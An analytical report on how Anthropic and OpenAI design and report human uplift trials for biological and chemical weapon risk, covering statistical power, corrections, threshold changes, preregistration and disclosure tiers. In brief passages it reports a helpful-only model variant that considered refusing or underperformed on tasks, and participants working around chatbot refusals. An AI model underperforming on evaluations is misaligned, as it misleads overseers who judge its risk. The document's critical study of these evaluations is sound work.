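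The 5× and 2.8× levels came from what Anthropic calls its threat analysis. The company considered written plans a much weaker test than real attacks, but used similar levels to be conservative. Only the lower level could serve as a conservative threshold. A group could reach 2.8× by averaging 70%, but 5× was out of reach because the control group would have had to average 20% or less. Giving the task to a few people without AI before testing any model could have shown Anthropic this problem.

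Anthropic's laboratory pilot in 2024 may have had a similar problem. Anthropic reports that all eight participants did surprisingly well at the basic procedures, including those who had only the internet, so the model had little room to help. Still, the control group's success suggested to Anthropic that a lack of hands-on experience might hold beginners back less than many people had assumed.

### The protocol trial of 2026

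For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence to write a complete protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point rubric and counted how many of the rubric's 18 critical failures it contained. Any one of these would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic would have called the result notable if the AI-assisted group had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the total. Because this threshold is an absolute number and not a ratio to the control group's result, a strong control group can't make it impossible to meet.

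All participants had 16 hours of working time, which they could spread over several days.

| Group | Size | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | not stated | not given in the text |
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial, with its own control group of 11) | 10 people | 4 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 3 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 3 | 4.3 |
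| Claude Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 runs | not applicable | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote "significantly better" protocols than the control group, but doesn't name a statistical test or give a p-value. The card's text doesn't give the control group's average score, though a chart shows the scores. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card, the averages in the chart range from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the model working alone. If these figures are correct, the control group earned about a quarter of the available marks, a similar share to 2025.

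With only six people in the control group, the trial was likely to detect only a very large effect, so readers would have learned very little if Anthropic had found no significant difference. A trial this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 0.05 significance level only if the difference is at least 2.8 × √(1/12 + 1/6) = 1.4 standard deviations. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. Correcting for the small sample raises the result to about 1.5.) If the difference were 1.4 standard deviations, the average person with the model would do better than about 92% of people without it.

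If "significantly" is meant statistically, Anthropic found a difference, so Mythos Preview probably helped these biologists a lot. But the measured effect may be too high. In a standard test, comparing 12 people with 6 gives a significant result only if the measured gap is more than about one standard deviation. If the true effect is smaller than that, any significant result will overestimate it.

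### Better than Opus 4.6

People with Mythos Preview averaged 2.3 fewer critical failures than people with Opus 4.6, but there are several reasons to be careful about reading this as clear progress from one model to the next.

Anthropic doesn't publish how much the counts varied within each group. With groups of 12 and 10, a gap of 2.3 is significant at the 0.05 level only if the counts have a standard deviation of less than about 2.6. Anthropic calls the Mythos Preview protocols "better on average" than the Opus 4.6 ones and uses "significantly better" only for the comparison with the control group, which suggests that the gap between the models may not be statistically significant. The best Mythos Preview protocol and the best Opus 4.6 protocol each had two critical failures.

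The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to the model. Anthropic included a virology uplift trial in its card for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and listed a virology protocol test in its card for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the three groups probably took part at different times. If so, Anthropic can't have randomly divided one pool of people among the three models, and one group may have had better biologists.

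People with Opus 4.5 averaged one critical failure fewer than people with Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 is the newer model. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this task, but the Opus 4.5 group also had four days instead of three, and Anthropic warns that different conditions may explain some of the differences. An extra day gives people more time to think, even if their working hours stay the same. Chance could also account for the gap. So something other than a newer model may have shifted the average by one critical failure, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.5 is only 1.3.

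Anthropic includes the Opus 4.5 trial for comparison, but its text gives no average for either the earlier control group of 11 or the later one of six. With those averages, readers could estimate how much the conditions mattered and compare each model with a control group that worked under the same conditions.

### Above 1.8 critical failures

The finding that people with Mythos Preview stayed above 1.8 critical failures is much more secure, because it doesn't depend on a control group or on any other model. The best of the 12 protocols had two critical failures, so every participant failed to reach the level that Anthropic had set for the average.

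Anthropic also published some extremes, which limit how much the counts can vary. It reports that the best protocol had two critical failures and that all but two participants had at least four. (This may refer to everyone in the trial or only to the Mythos Preview group.) If the counts are whole numbers, an average of 4.3 means that the 12 people had 51 or 52 critical failures between them. The most spread-out counts that fit are two people with 2, nine with 4 and one with 12, which give a standard deviation of 2.5 and a 95% interval that starts at about 2.7. Any other set that fits has a smaller standard deviation. So even on the least favourable assumption, the true average for biologists like these is probably well above 1.8.

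The conclusion would probably hold even if the released model was more capable than the earlier snapshot that participants used. For the conclusion to fail, the released model would have had to reduce the average from 4.3 critical failures per protocol to below 1.8. That drop of 2.5 is larger than the measured gap between Opus 4.6 and the Mythos Preview snapshot, so it seems unlikely between two versions of one model.

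Anthropic also had the model work alone in five runs, to check whether more tools would bring out abilities that the human participants had failed to use. The results support the same conclusion. The protocols from these runs had three to five critical failures each and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the Mythos Preview group, so the best run beat about ten of the 12 people. In these five attempts, better tools didn't bring the model near 1.8. But the model did about as well without a biologist as with one, so the biologists' training may have added little. If so, someone with much less training might get a similar protocol by letting the model work alone. A trial that included such people could test this, but everyone in this one had a PhD-level background.

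An average can also hide a few people who succeed, and a developer worried about weapons should care whether anyone does, even if most people fail. No participant wrote a complete protocol, but with only 12 people this is weak evidence. If 22% of such biologists could write one with the model's help, a group of 12 would still include none of them about one time in 20. Even if the average had been at Anthropic's level of 1.8 critical failures, some protocols could have had none. If each of the 18 critical failures occurred independently 10% of the time, about 15% of protocols would have none.

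Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out, so the trial could overstate the danger in that respect.

### Ten people and a harder question

In its ten-person trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to develop a credible plan for a catastrophe. They had the model, web search and up to 16 hours. Several outside experts graded each plan independently. Anthropic reports no control group for the trial.

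Anthropic would have considered the result notable if even one participant had produced a plan that graders judged credible to carry out and substantially improved by the model, provided that the results also stood out from those of earlier models. Testing for a single such plan suits the threat better than taking an average, because one capable attacker is enough to cause harm. No plan met the test, and graders found technical gaps even in the best ones. They also found that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem.

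Ten people are too few to reliably detect an uncommon ability. If one biologist in ten could write such a plan with the model's help, a trial of this size would have a 35% chance of including none of them. If one in five could, the chance would be 11%.

The graders also had to make a difficult comparison. Anthropic writes that it measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, so a grader would have to imagine what this biologist would have written three years earlier, with weaker AI models and the internet of that time. Two careful experts could easily disagree about that. Anthropic reports the graders' overall conclusion but not their individual marks or how well they agreed.

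The requirement that results stand out from those of earlier models could also hide gradual gains. If each model helped slightly more than the one before, the gains could add up over several releases without standing out in any one trial.

### Changes in reporting between 2025 and 2026

The 2026 card gives more detail. Anthropic published the exact size of each group in the protocol trial, the participants' level of training, their working hours and the size of the rubric. It also gave the average number of critical failures for each group that used a model, along with some of the best and worst results. It disclosed that some groups had more days than others, which weakens its own comparisons and which outsiders could not have discovered. Two working days are about 16 hours, so the time allowance may not have changed much since 2025, but the 2026 card states it clearly.

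Anthropic described the protocol trial in its 2026 card better overall than the 2025 trial, but left some useful details out of the text. The 2025 text gave the control group's average, named the companies that supplied the participants and identified Deloitte as the grader. The text on the protocol trial includes none of these, and gives no "±" for any group, not even an undefined one. Readers can therefore calculate uplift from the text of the 2025 card but not from the text of the 2026 card.

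### The trials after Mythos Preview

Later cards don't report any continuation of the protocol trial. The table lists Anthropic's human trials on chemical and biological risks, where it has published the group sizes. In these trials, the number of people working without the model has fallen since late 2025.

| Trial | People with the model | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pilot, 2024 | eight in total across both groups | |
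| Planning trial, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 8 to 10 for each model | 8 to 10 |
| Protocol trial, Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 |
| Protocol trial, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 10 and 12 | 6 |
| Catastrophe planning, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 10 | none reported |
| Catastrophe planning, Mythos 5, June 2026 | 15, in five teams | none reported |
| Chemical trial, Mythos 5, June 2026 | 7 | 3 |

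For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. It reports "significant uplift" over the control group but publishes no scores. With so small a control group, a test based on rankings could not have met the stricter 0.005 level, even if everyone with the model outscored everyone without it. There are 120 ways to pick three people out of ten, so if the model made no difference, the three without it would take the bottom three places by chance one time in 120. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, so its lowest possible p-value is 2 in 120, or 0.017.

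Anthropic also changed the catastrophe-planning trial, using five teams instead of ten individuals. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced user of AI models. Such teams are probably more like a serious attacker than a biologist working alone. But readers can't compare the results with those for Mythos Preview, because a team of three may do better than one person with any model. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, and every plan had at least one critical gap. All five teams made the same basic choice of weapon. If they did so because they all consulted the same model, their plans provide less evidence than five independent attempts would.

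The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be approaching CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using AI models and had 16 hours to design a defence. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all the specialist teams, which suggested to Anthropic that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

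Every team had the model, however, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, but Anthropic reports no group that attempted it that way. Luck may also have played a part, since non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five if the six teams finished in random order. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, with two specialist and three non-specialist teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. Their opinion deserves some weight, but people who have just relied on a tool for two days may misjudge what they could do without it.

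Anthropic also weakened its check that earlier snapshots resembled the released models. It used automated tests to compare the earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview with the released model, but writes that it made no direct comparison for Mythos 5 and expected the two to be broadly similar. It also noticed that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of tasks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic suspected that the helpful-only version had worse scientific weaknesses than the final model, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. All of these problems would tend to make the released model look less helpful than it is, which is the more dangerous error when claiming that a model falls short of CB-2.

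The Mythos 5.1 card doesn't make clear whether Anthropic ran an uplift trial. Anthropic refers to "uplift trials" in several places, but its table of evaluations doesn't list one and it reports no results from a control group. It may be using the phrase for its expert panels, who probed the model and rated how much it helped. Their ratings varied widely. Two chemists considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero, meaning that it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the card, asks Anthropic to run its human evaluations on a larger scale.

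Anthropic now says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. This seems reasonable for Claude Opus 5, released in July, which Anthropic describes as no more capable overall than the earlier Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5.1 fits the exception less well, because Anthropic calls it "generally more capable than previous models". Anthropic doesn't say whether it applied the exception to that model.

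## Choices that a summary may leave out

Outsiders could find the unreachable ceiling in Anthropic's 2025 trial because the company published the control group's score. They can't check studies that a developer never mentions or measurements that it leaves out. Even an accurate summary depends on choices about what to report, and those choices can bias a conclusion even if nobody meant to mislead.

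### How honest choices bias a result

With ten people in each group, about 22% of studies would show no benefit from a bee model that doubles the share of workable plans. If the company runs five such studies, there is a 72% chance that at least one will show no benefit. The company may report only that one without meaning to hide the others. The team may think of the others as pilots, and each will have had some real fault, such as a confusing task or a participant who fell ill. People look hardest for faults in results they didn't expect, so a team that expects a harmless model will find more faults in the studies that show uplift. If the system card includes only the study that showed no benefit, it will mislead readers even if every figure in it is correct.

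Researchers also leave out some of the outcomes they measured. The company might record each plan's mark, its fatal errors, the time taken and the writer's confidence, then report only the marks and errors because space is short. If the model mainly saved time, readers will conclude that it did nothing. Leaving out whole studies or single outcomes is usually called selective reporting.

Researchers also have to decide whether to exclude a participant who left after an hour, and whether to combine several tasks into one score. If they decide after seeing the data, they know which way each decision moves the result. They can also change the design partway through. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a study in which the research organisation RAND had teams of three plan a biological attack, some with access to a chatbot. After noticing that some teams struggled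 to get past the chatbot's safety features, RAND added a team with long experience of such models. That team scored almost twice as high as the comparable ones. RAND took this to mean that the choice of people mattered more than access to a chatbot, but it could also mean that a chatbot helps a lot once people know how to use it. Readers can weigh both explanations only because RAND reported the change.

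A developer may also leave a threshold vague until it sees the results. Suppose the beekeeping company promises to add warnings once its model "significantly helps" beginners. If it first discusses what "significantly" means after measuring an uplift of 12 points, 12 points may seem small.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4, its best model at the time. Everyone attempted five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions.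 The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals, so the study may understate how much GPT-4 could have helped them.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI cautions that a model's long answers may simply lead people to write more. The study found no clear effect on originality, time taken or how hard people found the tasks.

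The choice of scoring rule for accuracy also mattered. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced ones. Walsh points out that someone who got everything else right could therefore score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons it made, and concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction.

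### What the correction does to the cut-off

If a model has no effect, fifty independent tests at the usual 5% significance level would produce 2.5 false alarms on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the set to 5% or less.

OpenAI says it tested every measure on each task for each cohort. It doesn't give the total, but five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests, and dividing a cut-off of 0.05 by 50 gives 0.001. The table shows how the cut-off affects a comparison between two groups of 25, with gaps in standard deviations (SD). It assumes one-sided tests, which detect only improvements, because OpenAI used them.

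| What the researcher tests | Tests | Cut-off | Smallest significant gap | Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.7 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total accuracy, experts only | 1 | 0.05 | 0.47 SD | about 79% |
| Total accuracy, each cohort | 2 | 0.025 | 0.57 SD | about 68% |
| Accuracy on each task, each cohort | 10 | 0.005 | 0.76 SD | about 43% |
| Every measure, task and cohort | 50 | 0.001 | 0.92 SD | about 23% |

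With 50 tests, the gap has to be almost twice as large to count as significant, and the study will miss a true gap of 0.7 standard deviations more than three times out of four.

OpenAI's footnote both drops the correction and replaces the separate results for each task with a total. A total is usually more precise because a person's good and bad luck on single tasks partly cancels out, so it might have revealed an effect that the separate tests would have missed even without the correction.

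The footnote doesn't specify a cohort. The experts' gap of 0.88 points would be significant at the 0.05 level only if the standard deviation of individual experts' average scores were below about 1.9 points, which is plausible. The students' gap of 0.25 points would require a standard deviation below about 0.5, which is much less plausible. The footnote therefore probably refers to the experts, or to both cohorts combined.

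### Was the correction a mistake?

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued in an essay on the study that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. He says the correction is meant to guard against researchers trying many comparisons without a prior hypothesis and reporting whichever one comes out significant. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious prior hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, so it needed only one test and no correction. According to OpenAI's own footnote, that test gives a significant result. Marcus concludes that OpenAI underreported the risk, probably by accident.

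Marcus is right about what the correction is for, though it is needlessly strict when outcomes move together, as accuracy and completeness surely do. His second premise, that accuracy was the obvious test, is easier to dispute. OpenAI lists its five measures side by side and doesn't name a main one. If GPT-4 had made people faster but no more accurate, a critic could have called speed the obvious test, since an attacker would also like to save time. Accuracy may look obvious now partly because a difference turned up there. Without a dated plan, neither Marcus nor OpenAI can show whether accuracy was the main outcome. One compromise would be to test each measure's total for each cohort, which makes ten tests and a cut-off of 0.005. The footnote doesn't give the p-value needed to tell whether the experts' result would pass.

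Some of Marcus's supporting evidence is weaker. On all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and he compares this to five coins landing the same way, a chance of 1 in 32. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so a few very able people in one group could have raised its count on several of them. He also picks out one task on which four of 25 experts succeeded with GPT-4 and one of 25 without it. If the model made no difference, at least four of those five successes would still fall in the AI-assisted group about 17% of the time. The correction is also meant to guard against choosing the most striking task after seeing the results.

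OpenAI can also say in its defence that it never claimed to have found no effect. It wrote that GPT-4 without refusals may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats. It also warned that significance tests guard against false positives, whereas false negatives may do far more harm when the question is whether a model is dangerous. These statements are candid, but they make "at most a mild uplift" harder to defend, because a non-significant result doesn't set an upper limit. If the footnote concerns the experts, the 95% interval around their 0.88 points could reach 1.9. OpenAI had not said beforehand how many points it would call mild, and it describes setting such levels as an open problem.

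On balance, Marcus has the better case, because the correction makes real effects too easy to miss in a study meant as an early warning. He also asked for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, which would settle the doubt about his second premise.

Marcus could make his argument only because OpenAI had published details such as the average differences, the awkward footnote and the number of people who reached a high score. If OpenAI had written only that it found no significant uplift, outsiders could not have known there was anything to dispute. Marcus also complained that OpenAI had named neither its statistical test nor its p-value, but OpenAI's appendix does name the tests and includes p-values for the analysis of high scores.

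### Evaluations missing from the Mythos Preview card

Anthropic says in its Mythos Preview card that it omitted some chemical and biological evaluations because Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated them, scoring too close to the top for the results to distinguish newer models. It left out an automated test of creative biology because expert testing had replaced it, and a set of short computational tasks because of concerns about their instructions and scoring. Anthropic adds that these evaluations had played a very limited role in its earlier assessments.

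The rest of the card gives some reason to doubt that Mythos Preview did alarmingly well on the tests that Anthropic dropped. Anthropic kept two long virology tasks on which the model passed the level the company calls notable, and a virology troubleshooting test on which it scored 0.574 against an expert average of 0.221. A company trying to hide high scores would presumably have dropped those as well. A saturated test also couldn't have helped Anthropic argue that the model falls short of CB-2, since success on a test can't show that a capability is missing.

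The creative biology test could matter more, because Anthropic's case that the model falls short of CB-2 rests partly on the model's lack of original ideas, and a creativity test presumably bears on that. Readers get expert opinions instead, which are more detailed but harder to compare across models. "Omitted" is also ambiguous, and one more sentence in the card could have told readers whether Anthropic didn't run these tests on Mythos Preview or ran them and withheld the scores.

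Anthropic later changed how it measured an outcome. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model that is less capable overall, Anthropic argued that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview and therefore needed no trials with people. Part of its evidence was a task in which models predict how well biological sequences will function. Earlier cards scored predictions across all the sequences, and on that measure Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Mythos Preview (0.786 against 0.768). The new card adds a score for only the top 5% of sequences, on which Opus 4.8 got −0.029 and Mythos Preview got 0.214. Anthropic says the new measure separates recent models better.

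That is a reasonable motive, since the two older scores are nearly equal. But Anthropic reports discovering the advantage by comparing its recent models, and the new measure happens to support its argument. Mythos Preview also led on the design part of the task under the old measure, so the argument doesn't depend on the new one alone. Anthropic printed the old scores next to the new ones, so readers can see the effect of the change.

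### What "significantly help" meant

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, CB-2 still depended on whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors. In the card, Anthropic said it took this to mean a major step-change, like the one a team would get from continuous access to a world-leading expert. It concluded that the model fell short of this and said it would probably revise the policy to match its intentions, which it did seven weeks later.

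In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic calls the new wording a "clarification" and says its earlier arguments would hold under either version. In its log of policy versions, the company says the update "revises" the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz also prefers "revision" in *Claude Opus 4.8*, his commentary on the card. He calls the new threshold strictly harder to pass and the change another weakening of the policy.

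There is good evidence that Anthropic intended a high threshold before it built Mythos Preview. The April card quotes an earlier version of the policy, which described raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. Anthropic also argued that CB-2 would be meaningless if it meant the same as CB-1. On the literal reading, many models already met the threshold, so crossing it would have revealed little.

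The two wordings still cover different models. Suppose a model halves the time an expert-backed team needs but can't replace any of its specialists. The old wording arguably covers it, but the new one doesn't, because it requires a model to substitute for scarce expertise. The real case is similar, since Anthropic wrote in April that it was uncertain how far Mythos Preview might speed up people who already had the expertise. That uncertainty bore directly on whether the model had crossed the threshold under the old wording, but it matters much less under the new one.

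Mowshowitz's "strictly harder" isn't quite right either, because the new threshold requires more substantial help from the model but less severe harm. The old threshold concerned damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the new one includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19. A model that could replace a specialist in making such a weapon might meet the new threshold but not the old one, so the change is more than a clarification.

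Anthropic explained its interpretation in the same document that announced the result. Even if the company had always understood the threshold this way, outsiders can't know whether it would have kept that interpretation if the results had been worse. It did state the literal reading and its plan to change the text, which at least gave critics something to check.

### Plans, conditions and registers

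Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analysis before anyone sees the data. If OpenAI had recorded that its main test would compare experts' total accuracy, readers would have had little to argue about. A developer can publish the plan, or deposit it with a third party that confirms the date and later compares the plan with the report. If no third party is available, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the plan's file. Any edit to the file would change the hash, so a reviewer who is later shown the plan can confirm that it is the original. Researchers may still depart from a plan, or explore the data for surprises, as long as they label what they added.

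The plan should state which results would make the developer give up its conclusion. OpenAI could have written that it would not call the uplift mild if the experts' 95% interval reached two points. Anthropic stated such conditions for Mythos Preview. One was that at least a third of its expert panel, and no fewer than three people, gave the model the highest grade for uplift, which Anthropic would have taken as a meaningful sign of possible CB-2 capability. No one on the panel gave that grade. A rule like this is much easier to check than a word like "mild", but Anthropic published it together with the result, so readers have to trust that Anthropic wrote the rule first.

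A developer could preregister the studies it expects to go well and never mention the others. Preventing this would require a register of every study begun, with an entry made at the start and a later note on what happened, even if the study was abandoned. An entry could be limited to the date, the model, the broad topic and the planned number of participants. A developer could leave a study off the register, but the contractors that recruit and grade would know about it, and so would any ethics board that had approved it. OpenAI's participants, for instance, gave their consent through Gryphon Scientific's ethics review process. An auditor could compare the register with the contractors' and ethics boards' records.

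### Vioxx and the limits of registration

Medicine has used registers for two decades, and the case of the painkiller Vioxx shows how they can help. In 2000 its maker, Merck, published a trial comparing Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. The published rates corresponded to 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen, and the article suggested that naproxen might protect the heart. The article left out three more heart attacks in the Vioxx group because they came after the cut-off date for counting heart problems. That cut-off was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems, where Merck hoped to show a benefit.

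Merck said that it had fixed the date in advance. Editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the article, later wrote that Merck had chosen the date shortly before the trial ended and had not told them or the academic authors. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a separate placebo-controlled trial found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. In the same month, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients.

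A detailed registration would have shown when Merck chose the cut-off date, and anyone could have asked why the date was earlier for heart problems. But a register doesn't include patients' records, so it would not have revealed the three missing heart attacks. The American drug regulator had the full count and published it in early 2001, but no regulator routinely receives the raw data from uplift studies.

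Registration also would not have stopped Merck from suggesting that naproxen protects the heart, or made it choose a placebo for comparison. A developer could likewise set a level of concern that no result could reach, like Anthropic's in 2025, preregister the trial, and follow the plan perfectly. An outsider who read the plan in advance might notice the problem, as long as the plan included the scoring method and the developer's estimate of how well the control group would do.

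### The case for describing instead of testing

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, after a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They write that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what participants do, including their mistakes and how they use the model. While preparing the pilot, for example, they saw a version of ChatGPT repeatedly tell people to press a red button on equipment that had none, which a comparison of average scores would not have revealed.

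They still want large studies. Their suggested rule of thumb for the size of the AI-assisted group is one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If a dedicated attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the group should have at least 100 people, so that the study can detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one such success. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

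The approach of Romero-Severson and colleagues suits studies of how a model helps people, and it makes good use of groups too small for a reliable average. But they assume that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. A developer with capability thresholds does need one, to decide whether a model has crossed them.

Descriptive results also give a developer more choice about what to report. A summary could quote a participant whom the model confused but leave out one who was stuck until the model helped. Preregistration can help too, if the developer lists the observations it will record and commits to publishing the counts for all of them. The Los Alamos researchers did something similar when they published a table showing which stages each of their ten participants had passed or failed.

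## Reasons for withholding details, and disclosure in tiers

A developer that preregisters all its studies still has to decide how much of each one to publish. People in the field give several reasons for keeping the public account short. Some of these reasons are good, but each applies to only part of a study.

### Details that could help an attacker

An information hazard is the risk that publishing true information helps someone cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed instructions for a critical part of an attack and little-known facts about specific pathogens. In an uplift study, such information is most likely to be in the task, the answer key, and whatever the participants and the model wrote. For example, a participant may have written a good plan for an attack, which nobody should publish.

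This argument hardly applies to the number of people in each group, how the developer recruited them, what "±" means or which analysis the developer planned. An attacker who learns that a control group had six people is no closer to a weapon. Many of the details missing from Anthropic's summaries would be just as harmless to publish.

Rubrics are a harder case because an attacker could use one for a weapons task as a checklist of what a good plan must contain, but readers need the rubric to judge whether easy marks distorted the uplift ratio. A developer could publish the range of scores, how many marks each broad stage carried, and how many marks nearly everyone earned. Anthropic did a little of this in 2026 when it disclosed how many points its rubric had.

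It is also hard to decide whether to disclose where participants failed. Attackers who knew which step defeated most participants would know where to spend money or hire an expert. Reviewers want the same information because a trial in which everyone fails at an artificial obstacle shows little about real attackers. Anthropic published the average number of critical failures without naming them. This seems a sensible compromise, though readers can't tell how easily someone could have fixed the failures.

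Transcripts of participants' conversations with the model may contain the study's most dangerous text, but they are also the best evidence of whether people used the model well. A transcript might show, for example, that a participant asked three questions and gave up. The developer could keep the text private and publish counts, such as how many questions each participant asked and how often the model refused.

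Disclosing a task's details is less hazardous when the task is a harmless substitute for a dangerous one, like the already published scientific procedure Anthropic used in its 2026 protocol trial. The most sensitive detail may then be why the developer chose the task, since the explanation could show an attacker which skills carry over to a weapon.

### Publicity as a hazard

Publicity about a danger can attract people to it even if every published fact is already known, a problem called an attention hazard. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from the industry body, reports on biological testing may increase the risks the tests are meant to measure. The Forum advises developers not to draw attention to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. Depending on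 the results, it also lets them withhold the branch of biology they tested and describe participants only in general terms.

The risk of drawing attackers' attention is a better reason to withhold an alarming finding than to withhold the details behind it. After Anthropic announced in 2025 that it couldn't rule out danger from Claude Opus 4, publishing a confidence interval was unlikely to attract anyone new. A finding of no uplift also gives attackers little reason to look closer, so this risk is a weak excuse for leaving details out of a reassuring report.

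### Reasons unrelated to weapons

Test material can lose its value once it is public, because later models may learn the answers in training and future participants may find them online. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish one example question from a private test and keep the rest secret. This works for a benchmark with dozens of questions, but an uplift trial may have only one task, and publishing it would reveal the whole test. The developer could instead publish a redacted version, or a task it no longer uses. Publishing results, group sizes and statistical methods doesn't spoil a test.

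Privacy is a reason to withhold anything that could identify a participant or a grader. In a group of ten biologists, a person's age, specialty and employer may be enough for a colleague to recognise them, and few people would want it known that they had planned a catastrophe, even for a study. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit details that would probably identify individual graders, and the same reasoning applies to participants. It doesn't justify withholding group averages or general qualifications, and a list of scores alone would rarely identify anyone.

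Contractors may have their own secrets. A firm that sells the same test to several developers would lose business if one of them published it. That is a reason to withhold the firm's questions, and perhaps its methods, but not the results of a study. Anthropic named its suppliers and its grader in 2025, so contractors don't always insist on anonymity. A developer that has agreed to strict confidentiality can try to negotiate less strict terms for its next study.

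Release schedules leave little time for writing. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers usually produce system cards on tight commercial schedules, and that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to consider results before a release. Checking material for hazards also takes time. On its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Frontier Model Forum commits to publishing material on this subject only after careful expert review.

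A tight schedule could explain why a developer has not analysed its transcripts by launch day. It doesn't explain why a card omits the group size, which the developer knew long before launch, or why a gap remains months later, when the developer could have revised the card. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own reporting criteria, and many needed only a few sentences.

### Epoch AI's judgment

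Ho and Berg, who examined eight developers' biological testing for Epoch AI in 2025, wrote that avoiding information hazards seemed "unlikely to be the full story", mainly because system cards leave out harmless details as well as dangerous ones. Besides the missing score range in Anthropic's planning trial, they mention that OpenAI's card for o3 didn't specify whether the people who probed the model for biological risks were experts. They add that developers arguably have an incentive to test or report too little, because evidence of danger would oblige them to take extra precautions. But they accept that some of the secrecy is probably justified and that the tradeoffs are difficult.

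Perhaps the strongest reply is that a developer can reveal a result by withholding something it normally publishes. Suppose a developer names the branch of biology it tested unless the results are alarming. An attacker who reads a card without that detail can guess that they were. The developer can prevent this only by leaving the detail out every time, even when it is harmless. A developer also can't take back what it has published, and may not foresee how someone could combine several details.

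This reply works for details that become sensitive only when the results are bad, such as the branch of biology or the name of the model. It doesn't work for a score range or the meaning of "±", which would be the same whatever the trial found, so Ho and Berg seem to be right about those.

Developers who withhold details aren't necessarily hiding bad results. A busy team may not notice that readers need the score range. Anthropic probably wasn't trying to conceal that its trial's ceiling was too low, since it published the control group's average. Outside evaluators withhold details too. Ho and Berg found two cases in which evaluators did not name the models they had tested, though the developers may have asked them not to.

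### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed in March 2025 that developers sort information from biological testing into three tiers. It recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard.

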